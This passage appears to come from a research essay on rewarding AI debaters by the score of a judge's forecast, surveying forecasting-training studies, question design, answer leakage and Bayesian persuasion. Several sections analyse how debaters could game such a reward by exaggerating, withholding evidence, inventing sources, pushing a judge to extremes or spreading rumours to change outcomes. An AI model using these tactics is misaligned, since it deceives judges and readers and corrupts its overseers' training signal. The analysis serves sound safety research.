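Most other recent work scores a model's own forecasts, without a judge. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models to reason about their own uncertainty. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains forecasting agents on real events and rewards them with the negative Brier score once the outcome is known. Over eight days of training, accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved. Waiting for real outcomes before computing the reward is therefore practical, at least for forecasters and short waits.

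*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the zero-sum contest to win the argument as a standard approach to learning from debate. No published experiment appears to have trained two opposed debaters on the score of their judge's forecast instead. The closest case is the slow-learning critic that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. They had frozen the solutions beforehand, so the critic faced no opponent that was learning to respond.

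Contested propositions would probably be even harder. A debater arguing about a tariff could face an equally stubborn or inconsistent judge, and would also sometimes earn a lower reward despite giving the judge a sensible forecast, because an unlikely outcome occurred.

### Which scoring rule to use

The same forecast is best under every strictly proper scoring rule, but the rules differ in how severely they punish each mistake, which can affect what a model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on forecasters by training the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, with a different scoring rule as the reward each time. The model saw only articles from before a cut-off date. It was then tested on 965 other questions.

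Besides the log and Brier scores, they tried the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. They also tried two rules from the beta family, which lets a designer choose where on the probability scale to penalise errors most. Beta(2,8) penalises them most at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) at probabilities near 50 per cent.

| Reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | Chance of ranking a true case above a false one |
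|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

About 28.5 per cent of the test events happened, and forecasting that rate for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Every reward improved on the untrained model, and the choice among the best rewards mattered much less than whether the model was trained. The results in the table come from one training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues ran the log and Brier versions three times each, the log version had a slightly better average Brier score, and the two ranked cases equally well.

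One difference persisted across those repeated runs. The researchers estimated how much of each model's error came from systematic bias, random variation and missing information. Training on the Brier score produced forecasts that contained more information about the outcome, while training on the log score produced less biased and steadier forecasts. Steadiness may matter more for debaters than for forecasters, because a judge's probability after a debate already varies for many reasons, but this is a guess based on one model and one set of questions.

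Beta(8,8) gave the worst Brier score and calibration of the five, which is a reason to test it before relying on it for contested propositions. It might look attractive for them because the evidence often leaves a judge near 50 per cent.

The log score gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 100 per cent that turns out to be wrong, so in practice the penalty needs a limit. Turtel and colleagues treated any forecast below 0.1 per cent as 0.1 per cent, and any above 99.9 per cent as 99.9 per cent. Beyond those limits, a debater would have no reason to care exactly where the judge's forecast fell. This matters little unless the proposition concerns a very rare event.

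For open-ended questions, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports better accuracy from combining a reward for correct answers with the Brier score than from using the Brier score alone. It suggests that with only the Brier score, a model with low confidence stops exploring because finding the right answer would raise its score only slightly. The paper used the Brier score alone for yes-or-no questions, the form a debated proposition normally takes.

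### Learning from one outcome at a time

The guarantee that a debater does best by leaving the judge at the right probability holds only on average. On a single claim that comes true, leaving the judge at 99 per cent earns 0.99 bits, while leaving the judge at 80 per cent earns only 0.68. But over five claims of which four come true, a debater who leaves the judge at 80 per cent each time gains 1.39 bits in total, and one who leaves the judge at 99 per cent loses 1.70.

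Small exaggerations take much longer to detect. If the right forecast is 80 per cent, pushing the judge to 90 lowers the score by an average of 0.06 bits per debate, but the difference varies from debate to debate by several times that amount. The average loss would reach twice its standard error, the usual sign that a difference is more than luck, only after roughly 200 resolved claims.

In training, Turtel and colleagues had the model try each question eight times and rewarded each attempt for beating the average of the eight. In a debate, this would cancel the judge's starting score, because every attempt on a question would share it. But it would also score all eight attempts against the same outcome, so on every claim that came true, the debate that produced the judge's highest forecast would score best. The researchers also left out a common step that rescales the rewards within each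 group, because rescaling would weaken the link between the scoring rule and what the model learns.

Repeated training on the same outcomes adds to the danger. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasters can drift towards 0 or 100 per cent after enough passes through their training questions, and suggests stopping early as one remedy. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, add that a reward based on one realised outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalises what happened. In the mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was much larger when correct answers set the reward than when a judge did, and they don't yet know why.

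### Good forecasts from exaggerated arguments

The main weakness of the forecast-score reward is that it depends on how good the judge's forecast is, not on whether the debater's statements are honest. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on a proper score, shows that a forecaster can lose score by missing relevant information or by turning it into the wrong probability. A debater can also lose score because the judge gives a sound argument too much or too little weight, and one way to correct for that is to argue dishonestly.

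The problem is easy to calculate in odds, where a probability of 80 per cent is 4 to 1. Arguments multiply the odds, so their weights add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a wary judge starts at even odds and gives every argument half its proper weight in log-odds. The judge then ends at the square root of the odds the debater argues for. A debater who believes 80 per cent and argues for exactly that moves the judge to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. To leave the judge at 4 to 1, the debater must argue as if the odds were 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

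Under the log score, the honest case has an expected reward of 0.22 bits and the exaggerated case 0.28. The debater could exaggerate by leaving out a study that found no effect, presenting a rough estimate as a firm one, or inventing a source. The judge would end up with the right probability but a false picture of the evidence. Anyone who read the debate less warily than the judge would get the probability wrong as well.

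Exaggeration can also lead to more exaggeration. A judge who notices it may start giving arguments a quarter of their weight, and a debater who believes 80 per cent would then have to argue for 256 to 1. If the judge instead trusts arguments too much and doubles their weight, the same debater should understate the case and argue for only 67 per cent.

The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study were, if anything, slightly underconfident after debates, while those in Michael and colleagues' experiment were overconfident when they felt most certain. A trainer could correct for a consistent bias before calculating the debaters' rewards. If the claims a judge puts at 67 per cent come true 80 per cent of the time, the trainer can score that judge's 67 as an 80, and the honest debater then earns the full reward for an 80 per cent forecast. The trainer would need to update the correction regularly,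 because debaters would change how they argue in response to it.

Debaters can still be dishonest even if the judge is perfectly calibrated. A debater who moves the judge to the right probability with an invented document earns as much as one who does it with a real document. The prosecutor in Wei and colleagues' experiment would have had no reason to drop the surveillance video when the defendant really was guilty. Discouraging false statements requires a separate audit penalty.

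A fully trusting judge creates a different problem, because the debater's simplest strategy is to state only a probability. The writer that Band and colleagues trained does something close to this, since its readers mostly had to copy the percentages it stated. The forecasts may be excellent, but the judge no longer checks anything, so the debater has a reason to be accurate only because the forecast will be scored against the eventual outcome. This makes the training poor preparation for propositions that never resolve.

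### Simulated judges and real ones

Training needs tens of thousands of verdicts, so the judge will usually be a model, and debaters will learn to adapt to its habits. Suppose the judge and the people who later read the debates all start at 50 per cent, but the judge gives arguments half their weight while the readers take them at face value. A debater who thinks a claim is 80 per cent likely will learn to argue as if it were 94 per cent likely, so that the judge ends at 80. The readers will then end at 94. By the debater's own estimate, the readers' log score will improve by an expected 0.11 bits, compared with 0.28 if they had ended at 80.

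Training against several kinds of judge would reduce the exaggeration without removing it. If half the judges discount arguments by 50 per cent and the rest take them at face value, debaters score best by arguing for about 85 per cent. The wary judges' forecasts are then too low and the trusting judges' forecasts too high.

Band and colleagues found encouraging evidence that training with simulated readers carries over to people. Their writer learned from a small model's imitation of Claude, yet its calibration error was almost the same with human readers (0.116) as with Claude (0.108). Despite these similar averages, people and Claude often differed in their confidence about particular paragraphs. The correlation between their confidence was 0.63 for this writer, compared with 0.89 between one person and another on a small sample.

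Most of the writer's confidence statements were also explicit percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. For vaguer wording in the biographies, the researchers gave Claude a list of meanings from an earlier study of human readers, with "likely" as 75 per cent and "possible" as 30 per cent. They did not settle how closely people and models agree on such phrases. No comparable list exists for how much weight to give an argument about steel imports, so a designer would need to measure how much the same debates change people's forecasts and the simulated judge's before relying on the simulated judge's scores.

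## Choosing questions that will resolve

A trainer can't use a forecast-score reward on the claim that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, because no official figure will settle it. The trainer can replace the claim with narrower questions, each with a date, a measurement and a named source, and score the judge's forecasts on those. The choice of questions then strongly affects what the debaters learn.

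### Breaking up a broad claim

Suppose a state will raise its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour on 1 January. A designer might write these five questions:

| Question | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Will official payroll figures show fewer restaurant jobs in the state next December than this December? | Whether jobs disappear in a low-paying industry | Whether they would have disappeared anyway, for example in a recession |
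| Will restaurant jobs grow more slowly there than in a neighbouring state that keeps its old minimum? | A rough comparison with what would have happened without the rise | Other differences between the two states |
| Will average weekly hours in the state's restaurants fall by at least 2 per cent over the year? | Employers who cut shifts instead of staff | Who loses the hours |
| Will the share of the state's teenagers in work fall by at least one percentage point within two years? | Workers who are especially likely to earn the minimum | Older low-paid workers |
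| Will a study commissioned now, with its method fixed in advance, estimate within three years that the rise reduced employment? | The causal claim itself | Slower effects, and what a different method would find |

A recession could make the answer to the first question "yes" even if the wage rise did no harm, and a boom could make it "no" even if the rise did harm. The commissioned study comes closest to the original claim but is also the slowest and most expensive. Even that study would provide little evidence about a rise to $25. None of the five questions covers the value judgement in the dispute.

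If the state hasn't decided whether to raise its minimum wage, the designer can ask what will happen if it does, but the trainer has to cancel the question if it doesn't. States may also be more willing to raise the minimum wage when their economies are strong, so even an accurate forecast doesn't isolate the effect of the law.

Some narrow questions tell the judge more about the broad claim than others. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure this as the value of information, the expected fall in uncertainty about the broad question once the narrow one resolves:

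value = H(p) − [r × H(p if yes) + (1 − r) × H(p if no)]

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Here p is the belief in the broad claim and r is the chance that the narrow question resolves "yes". H is 1 bit for a belief of 50 per cent and 0 for certainty. Suppose a judge starts at 50 per cent and thinks the two answers to the neighbouring-state question are equally likely. If "yes" would move the judge to 60 per cent and "no" to 40, the question is worth 0.03 bits. If the commissioned study would move the same judge to 80 or 20 per cent, it is worth 0.28 bits.

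Dai and colleagues tested whether language models can find informative questions. For each of 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a bet serves as a probability, a model proposed a narrower question that should resolve within a given 30-day window. The researchers then measured how far the market moved when the narrower question resolved. The movement averaged 0.016 bits for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the largest movement picked in hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing, so a designer shouldn't leave the choice of questions entirely to a model.

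Small differences in wording can matter a lot. When the broad question was whether any jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, one model generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The market moved by 0.135 bits on the arrests but by only 0.002 bits on the charges four days later. Among pairs of very similar questions with numerical thresholds, 84 per cent used different thresholds and 24 per cent resolved differently. A designer could reduce this problem by asking about several thresholds, such as falls of 1, 2 and 4 per cent in restaurant hours.

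### Writing questions automatically

Training takes thousands of questions, too many to write by hand. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. Language models with web search drafted 14,073 questions from them and added precise criteria for deciding the answers. Other models then checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a model could later find the answer. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained.

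Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro determined the outcomes a few months later, with Claude Opus 4.5 used when they disagreed. An expert who checked 100 of the results found two reversed outcomes and two questions that should have been cancelled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 per cent, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 9.8. They estimate that 3.9 per cent of the questions had no valid answer, compared with about 8 per cent on Metaculus, where people write the questions. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question, or about 325 hours for the full set.

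Random errors at this rate would do little damage. If 5 per cent of outcomes were recorded the wrong way round, the best forecast for a certain event would be 95 per cent instead of 100. Errors in one direction are more harmful. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Answering it required a search of the sanctions database, but Gemini found no reports of the additions and resolved the question wrongly. If a resolver treats missing news as a "no", debaters will learn to argue that obscure events won't happen.

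### How long to wait

Some payroll figures arrive within months, but the commissioned study would take up to three years, and by then the trainer would probably have replaced the model. Questions about the very near future avoid this delay. *FutureWorld* generates an average of 2,047 questions a day, and the pipeline in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) requests questions that resolve within 24 hours. But these questions are among the least like the contested proposition, because a minimum wage has no measurable effect on employment in a day.

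*AlphaBet* asks for forecasts on several dates before each event resolves and scores every one, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. In a debate about the number of restaurant jobs in December, the judge could forecast in January, May and September, with new evidence each time. But all three forecasts would be scored against the same outcome, so a recession in November could make them all inaccurate.

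### Past questions with hidden answers

To avoid waiting, researchers usually train on questions that have already resolved. They choose events that happened after the model's original training data ended, and show the model only documents from before the outcome. This works only if the answer stays hidden, but it can leak in several ways.

If a question has already resolved, the model may remember the outcome. Telling it to ignore what it knows isn't enough, because a model can avoid mentioning later events while its forecasts still benefit from knowing them (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, 2026). Search engines can also return information from after the cutoff date, even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 resolved questions and found that this happened routinely. It recommends using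 frozen copies of the web instead.

The question can also give away the answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes the OpenForesight dataset, for which one language model wrote questions from news articles and another selected the best. More than 40 per cent of the selected questions contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. A model trained on questions with these leaks left in got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the wording.

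The fact that a question is being asked can be a clue to its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of asking whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. A forecaster who knows the test is in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The paper advises testers to use only questions for which they could already have confirmed any possible answer.

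If a question's outcome has leaked to a debater, that debater gets the most reward by pushing the judge to certainty, so training on leaked questions teaches exaggeration. If the judge also knows the outcome, the judge's first forecast is already nearly perfect and the debaters have almost nothing to gain. The trainer therefore has to check what the debaters and the judge know and what the documents contain. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) offers a way to estimate the effect of leakage by comparing a model's errors on questions from before and after its training cutoff, adjusting for the questions' difficulty.

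### The noise in a single outcome

A single outcome is noisy evidence of the right forecast. Levy (2025) measured how much this noise slows learning in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model received a higher reward the closer it got to the correct answer. For another copy, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and drew a random outcome from it, so a problem with the answer 70 came out as "yes" 70 per cent of the time.

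After 512 problems, the first copy got about 75 per cent right and the second about 65 per cent. A third copy, rewarded only for presenting its answer in the right format, got about 67.5 per cent. The random outcomes were therefore slightly worse than no useful feedback. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, they ended up assigning a probability of 50 per cent to every question.

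Levy later acknowledged that part of the problem may have been the rescaling step that Turtel and colleagues left out, which divides each attempt's reward by the spread of rewards within its group. *AlphaBet*, which also leaves the step out, shows why it distorts forecasts. Suppose the right forecast is 80 per cent and the attempts cluster around it. Small differences between them affect the Brier score about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread removes this difference, so the cases where the event doesn't happen count for a quarter of what they should. The training then pushes forecasts towards odds of about 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, instead of 4 to 1.

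Levy got better results by using current Polymarket prices as the target instead of outcomes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way matched the prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Prices are less noisy than outcomes and don't require waiting, but a debater trained on them learns to bring the judge's estimate to the market price, even when that price is wrong. Many contested propositions also have no market.

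### What outcome-trained forecasters can do

Other researchers have had more success training on outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions that resolved within days or weeks. On 293 Metaculus questions, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell by about half. A model seven times larger without this training scored 0.211. The original model was barely better than answering 50 per cent every time, which scores 0.25. The researchers work for a company that sells the method.

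The OpenForesight work, from December 2025, produced 52,183 training questions from about 248,000 news articles. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these and 2,000 Metaculus questions had a better Brier score on 302 new questions than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model 15 times its size. The smaller model was less accurate than some of the other large models.

More recent systems also learn to look for evidence. *AlphaBet* raised accuracy from 41.6 to 50.5 per cent on one set of questions and from 51.3 to 57.9 per cent on another. Its Brier scores fell from 0.731 to 0.626 and from 0.612 to 0.528. These scores run higher because many of its questions have several possible answers. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that practically tied with Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions (0.254 against 0.256), at about 5 per cent of the running cost.

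These models forecast alone. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, December 2025) tested whether models improve by reading each other's forecasts. In groups of three, each model gave a probability and its reasons for 202 Metaculus questions, then read the group's answers and revised its own. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were grouped together and given the same information, the log loss of their median forecast (lower is better) fell from 0.501 to 0.481. Three copies of one model did slightly worse after reading each other's answers, though the change could be due to chance.

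The improvement among different models was small and is weak evidence. Its p-value was 0.017, but the researchers made four comparisons, and a standard correction would raise it to about 0.07. The models' task was also to agree on a good forecast, whereas debaters argue opposite sides. Still, the result is a reason to test debates between different models, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

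### Questions that are too easy

Good scores can come from easy questions. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announced a plan, questions about whether the plan would happen within three months almost always resolved "no". If 5 per cent of such questions resolve "yes", someone who always answers 5 per cent gets a Brier score of about 0.05 without knowing anything about the individual plans.

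Rewarding debaters only for improving on the judge's first forecast doesn't fully solve this. A judge who doesn't know how rarely such plans succeed might start at 50 per cent. Moving that judge to 5 per cent earns an average of 0.71 bits, and a debater could do it every time by pointing out that large institutions are slow. The remark is true and useful the first time, but after that the debater earns the reward for very little.

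Comparing forecasts with the base rate, the overall frequency of "yes", exposes the problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) makes this comparison for about 1,500 Polymarket questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards. Always giving the base rate scored 0.216, while four Claude models without web search scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The base rate alone therefore achieved at least half of the models' apparent advantage over always answering 50 per cent. The models' scores may also overstate their forecasting ability, because three of the four had training data that extended past the start of the test period.

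Scores varied more by topic than by version of Claude. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics (on only 34 questions) and 0.205 on sports. A trainer should therefore compare debaters with the base rate for each topic, because otherwise a change in the mix of questions could look like progress.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proper scoring rules normally assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event, but public forecasts can affect it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 statement of this assumption, which rules out influence on the event by either the forecaster or the person paying for the forecast.

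Suppose a judge publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and depositors react. The real chance of failure is 10 per cent if the judge says 0 and 90 per cent if the judge says 100, rising evenly in between. Only a forecast of 50 per cent matches the chance it produces, and its Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. A forecast of 100 per cent makes failure 90 per cent likely, so its average score is 0.10, and a forecast of 0 has the same average. Debaters would therefore earn more by pushing the judge from 50 per cent to either extreme, even if doing so caused the bank to fail.

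*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that strictly proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) found a partial solution for yes-or-no questions. If the forecast's influence is limited, a suitable rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close as the designer likes to one that is accurate once its own effect is counted. The paper also proved that this is impossible in general for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

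Past questions avoid the problem, because nobody can change an outcome that has already happened. For live questions, the trainer can keep forecasts secret until the questions resolve. To find out whether publishing forecasts affects outcomes, the trainer could publish a random half and see whether those come true more often than the secret ones. This test wouldn't detect a debater who used internet access to spread a rumour about the bank, or a judge who owned restaurants and was deciding how many people to employ. The trainer would have to restrict what debaters can do and exclude judges who can influence the outcome.

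### Whether the skill carries over

Debaters could become very good at the narrow questions without getting any better at the broad one. Recent hiring probably predicts the number of restaurant jobs next December well, so a debater could give the judge an excellent forecast by extending the latest trend, without explaining anything about wages.

A trainer could check for this by training debaters on the first four questions in the minimum-wage table, across many states, and testing them on the fifth. If the judge's forecasts of payroll figures improve but forecasts of what careful studies will find do not, the skill isn't transferring.

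Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill transfers. Training on OpenForesight improved the model's calibration on general-knowledge and science questions. It also made the model's forecasts about events up to 2028 more consistent with one another, by 44 per cent on one measure and 19 per cent on another, although consistent forecasts can all be wrong. But training only on open-ended questions didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no Metaculus questions, so even a change of format can limit transfer.

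Answers to narrow questions can also help models forecast broader ones. When Dai and colleagues told other models how Claude Opus 4.6's narrow questions had resolved, their average Brier score on the broader questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Bosse and colleagues had a model forecast three to five smaller questions before each main one, and its score on 500 main questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Some of that gain may have come from the extra research, which took place two days later.

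In all these tests, the broader question eventually had an answer too. No published experiment appears to have tested whether training on resolvable questions improves judgement on claims that never resolve, where people can disagree about what the narrow answers mean. Two economists might both accept that restaurant hours fell by 3 per cent and still disagree about whether higher minimum wages cost jobs. The debaters' training would have rewarded them for forecasting the 3 per cent, but not for helping the judge decide how much weight to give that figure.

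## Rewarding appropriate uncertainty

A judge who hears that restaurant hours fell by 3 per cent may be right to stay unsure whether the minimum wage reduced employment. In that case, a debater who leaves the judge unsure has done a good job. When a claim resolves, a reward based on the judge's forecast score already encourages this, because a debater expects to score highest by leaving the judge at the debater's own honest estimate. When a claim doesn't resolve, the designer has to decide how much doubt is appropriate. Calibration alone isn't enough to decide this, because a judge can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the case at hand.

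### What calibration leaves out

The meteorologist Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), split the average Brier score for a set of forecasts into three parts:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration error − informativeness

To calculate them, sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Let b be the share of all the claims that came true. In each group, let f be the stated probability and o the share that came true. Then:

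base-rate uncertainty = b(1 − b)

calibration error = average of (f − o)²

informativeness = average of (o − b)²

Both averages give each group a weight equal to its share of the forecasts.

Suppose a judge hears 100 debates, each about a different claim. After 50 of them, the judge gives the claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, and 35 of those claims turn out to be true. After the other 50, the judge gives the claim a 20 per cent chance, and 5 turn out to be true. The base rate is 40 per cent, so the base-rate uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The judge's estimate is ten points too high in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. The shares of true claims in the two groups, 70 and 10 per cent, are each 30 points from the base rate, so the informativeness is 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score is 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.16.

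A second judge ignores the debates and says 40 per cent, the base rate, every time. This judge's calibration error is 0, but so is the informativeness, and the Brier score of 0.24 is worse than the first judge's. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe base-rate uncertainty as the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. A debater rewarded only for the judge's calibration could get the maximum by teaching the judge to say 40 per cent every time.

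Calibration is easier to repair than informativeness, because a trainer can relabel a biased judge's forecasts to match past results. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that no such relabelling can improve informativeness. If the judge gave the same forecast for a true claim and a false one, relabelling won't separate them.

Band and colleagues define a text as calibrated if it lets its readers make calibrated forecasts. A text that left every reader at the base rate would meet that definition. Their log-score reward is stricter because it also depends on resolution, which is how well forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. Murphy split the Brier score into terms that include calibration and resolution, and Bröcker showed that proper scores in general can be split the same way.

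Murphy's split can also show what goes wrong when models confer. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 Polymarket questions without web search. When three copies answered separately and software averaged their forecasts, calibration error was 0.020 and informativeness was 0.110. When the copies read and criticised each other's answers, calibration error was the same, but informativeness was 0.100. When they had to keep revising until they nearly agreed, informativeness was 0.094, the lowest of the five arrangements tested.

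These results fit the researchers' prediction that pressure to agree would suppress useful dissent. The evidence is weak, though, because none of the differences in Brier score was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### The prosecutor who chooses the investigation

A judge can also be calibrated, learn something, and still serve the interests of whoever supplied the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who always wants a conviction. Everyone knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but must report the results in full.

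With no investigation, the judge puts every defendant's chance of guilt at 30 per cent and acquits them all. If an investigation revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each incriminated defendant then has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent.

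| Investigation | Judge's belief in guilt | Convictions per 100 | Wrong verdicts per 100 | Calibration error | Informativeness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% for all | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 50% for 60, 0% for 40 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Full | 100% for 30, 0% for 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

In every row, the judge knows how the test works, reasons perfectly and is perfectly calibrated. The prosecutor's test improves the judge's Brier score compared with no investigation, but the verdicts are wrong just as often. The judge now convicts innocent defendants instead of freeing guilty ones.

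The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision has a threshold. The judge's average belief is 30 per cent under all three investigations, since honest evidence can't raise a rational person's belief on average. A prosecutor paid in proportion to that belief would have no reason to prefer one investigation over another. A prosecutor paid for guilty verdicts would choose the misleading test, so a designer should avoid paying debaters a fixed prize for getting the judge past 50 per cent.

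A proper score gives the prosecutor a reason to reveal everything. If the reward is the improvement in the judge's Brier score, the three investigations earn the prosecutor 0, 0.06 and 0.21. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that full disclosure is best for the sender when the sender's payoff is a convex (upward-curving) function of the receiver's belief, as the expected reward is under a proper score.

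The example assumes that the prosecutor can't lie about the result or hide it, whereas the trained prosecutor in Wei and colleagues' experiment invented evidence. The example still applies to honest debaters, because they choose which documents to look for. Kamenica (2019) notes in a review of this literature that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides what to reveal, as long as the judge can verify what is revealed.

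Checking the judge's calibration over many cases doesn't solve the problem either. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who makes a forecast every day for a listener who follows the advice only while past forecasts match the outcomes. In its example, tomorrow's weather has an 80 per cent chance of being the same as today's. An honest expert forecasts an 80 per cent chance of rain after a rainy day and 20 per cent after a dry one. But the expert can also forecast 60 per cent on two-thirds of the days after rain and one-third of the days after dry weather, and 40 per cent on the rest. It then rains on 60 per cent of the days with a 60 per cent forecast and 40 per cent of the others, so the expert passes the test.

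The vaguer forecasts have a long-run Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the honest ones. Jain and Perchet prove that an expert who faces a high enough penalty for failing the calibration test can still earn as much as the prosecutor-style sender. They also cite an older result that someone who knows nothing about the weather can learn to pass such a test. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) gives an algorithm for learning which forecasts most benefit the sender while staying unbiased wherever they affect the receiver's choice.

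### Do language models learn to do this?

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) tested models in a setting based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. One model tried to move another's view of a controversial claim on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 shifted the other model's view by an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three. Cheng and You also trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on these shifts, which raised its three-round average from 0.21 to 0.38. The trained model was also more persuasive with two other listeners, though only slightly so with one of them.

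Cheng and You suggest that the larger models disclosed information strategically, because those models' messages became less similar to one another as the conversation went on. This evidence is indirect, since a model could vary its messages simply because it had more to say. The researchers didn't compare the models with the best disclosure strategy for each claim. The shifts in listeners' beliefs also suggest a cause besides the prosecutor's method. Rational listeners' beliefs wouldn't rise on average, and Cheng and You acknowledge that their listeners weren't fully rational.

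Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, came closer to the original example by having language models play a prosecutor and a judge. They report reproducing the theoretical results, but they used a game-solving algorithm to search for the best prompts and built the theory's assumption of a committed sender into the game. Language models can therefore carry out the strategy with help, but it is still unknown whether ordinary debate training would lead them to it.

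### What the judge's doubt should match

When there is no outcome to check against, a designer needs another number to compare the judge's probability with. It could come from the evidence both sides share, from similar past cases or from a panel of informed people. These numbers can differ widely. For the claim that a minimum-wage rise will reduce restaurant jobs, the evidence might support 80 per cent, past cases might suggest 35, and a panel might average 55.

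The evidence-based standard already exists as a training reward, though for judges and not debaters. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how strongly each piece of evidence in Old Bailey trials pointed to guilt. They calculated the probability that followed from the ratings, e, and trained models acting as the court with this reward:

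reward = 1 − |p₁ − e|

p₁ is again the judge's final probability. Scoring by the plain distance between p₁ and the target encourages exaggeration when the target is an outcome of 0 or 1, but not when it is a known probability such as 0.8.

If debaters received this reward, they could hedge by withholding evidence. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and there are three independent pieces of evidence. The first is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by 4. The second multiplies them by 2 and the third by a half. Together they support odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If both debaters leave out the first piece, the other two cancel and the evidence presented supports 50 per cent, so the debaters earn the full reward of 1 if the judge stays at 50. If they present everything and the judge moves to 75 per cent instead of 80, they earn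 only 0.95.

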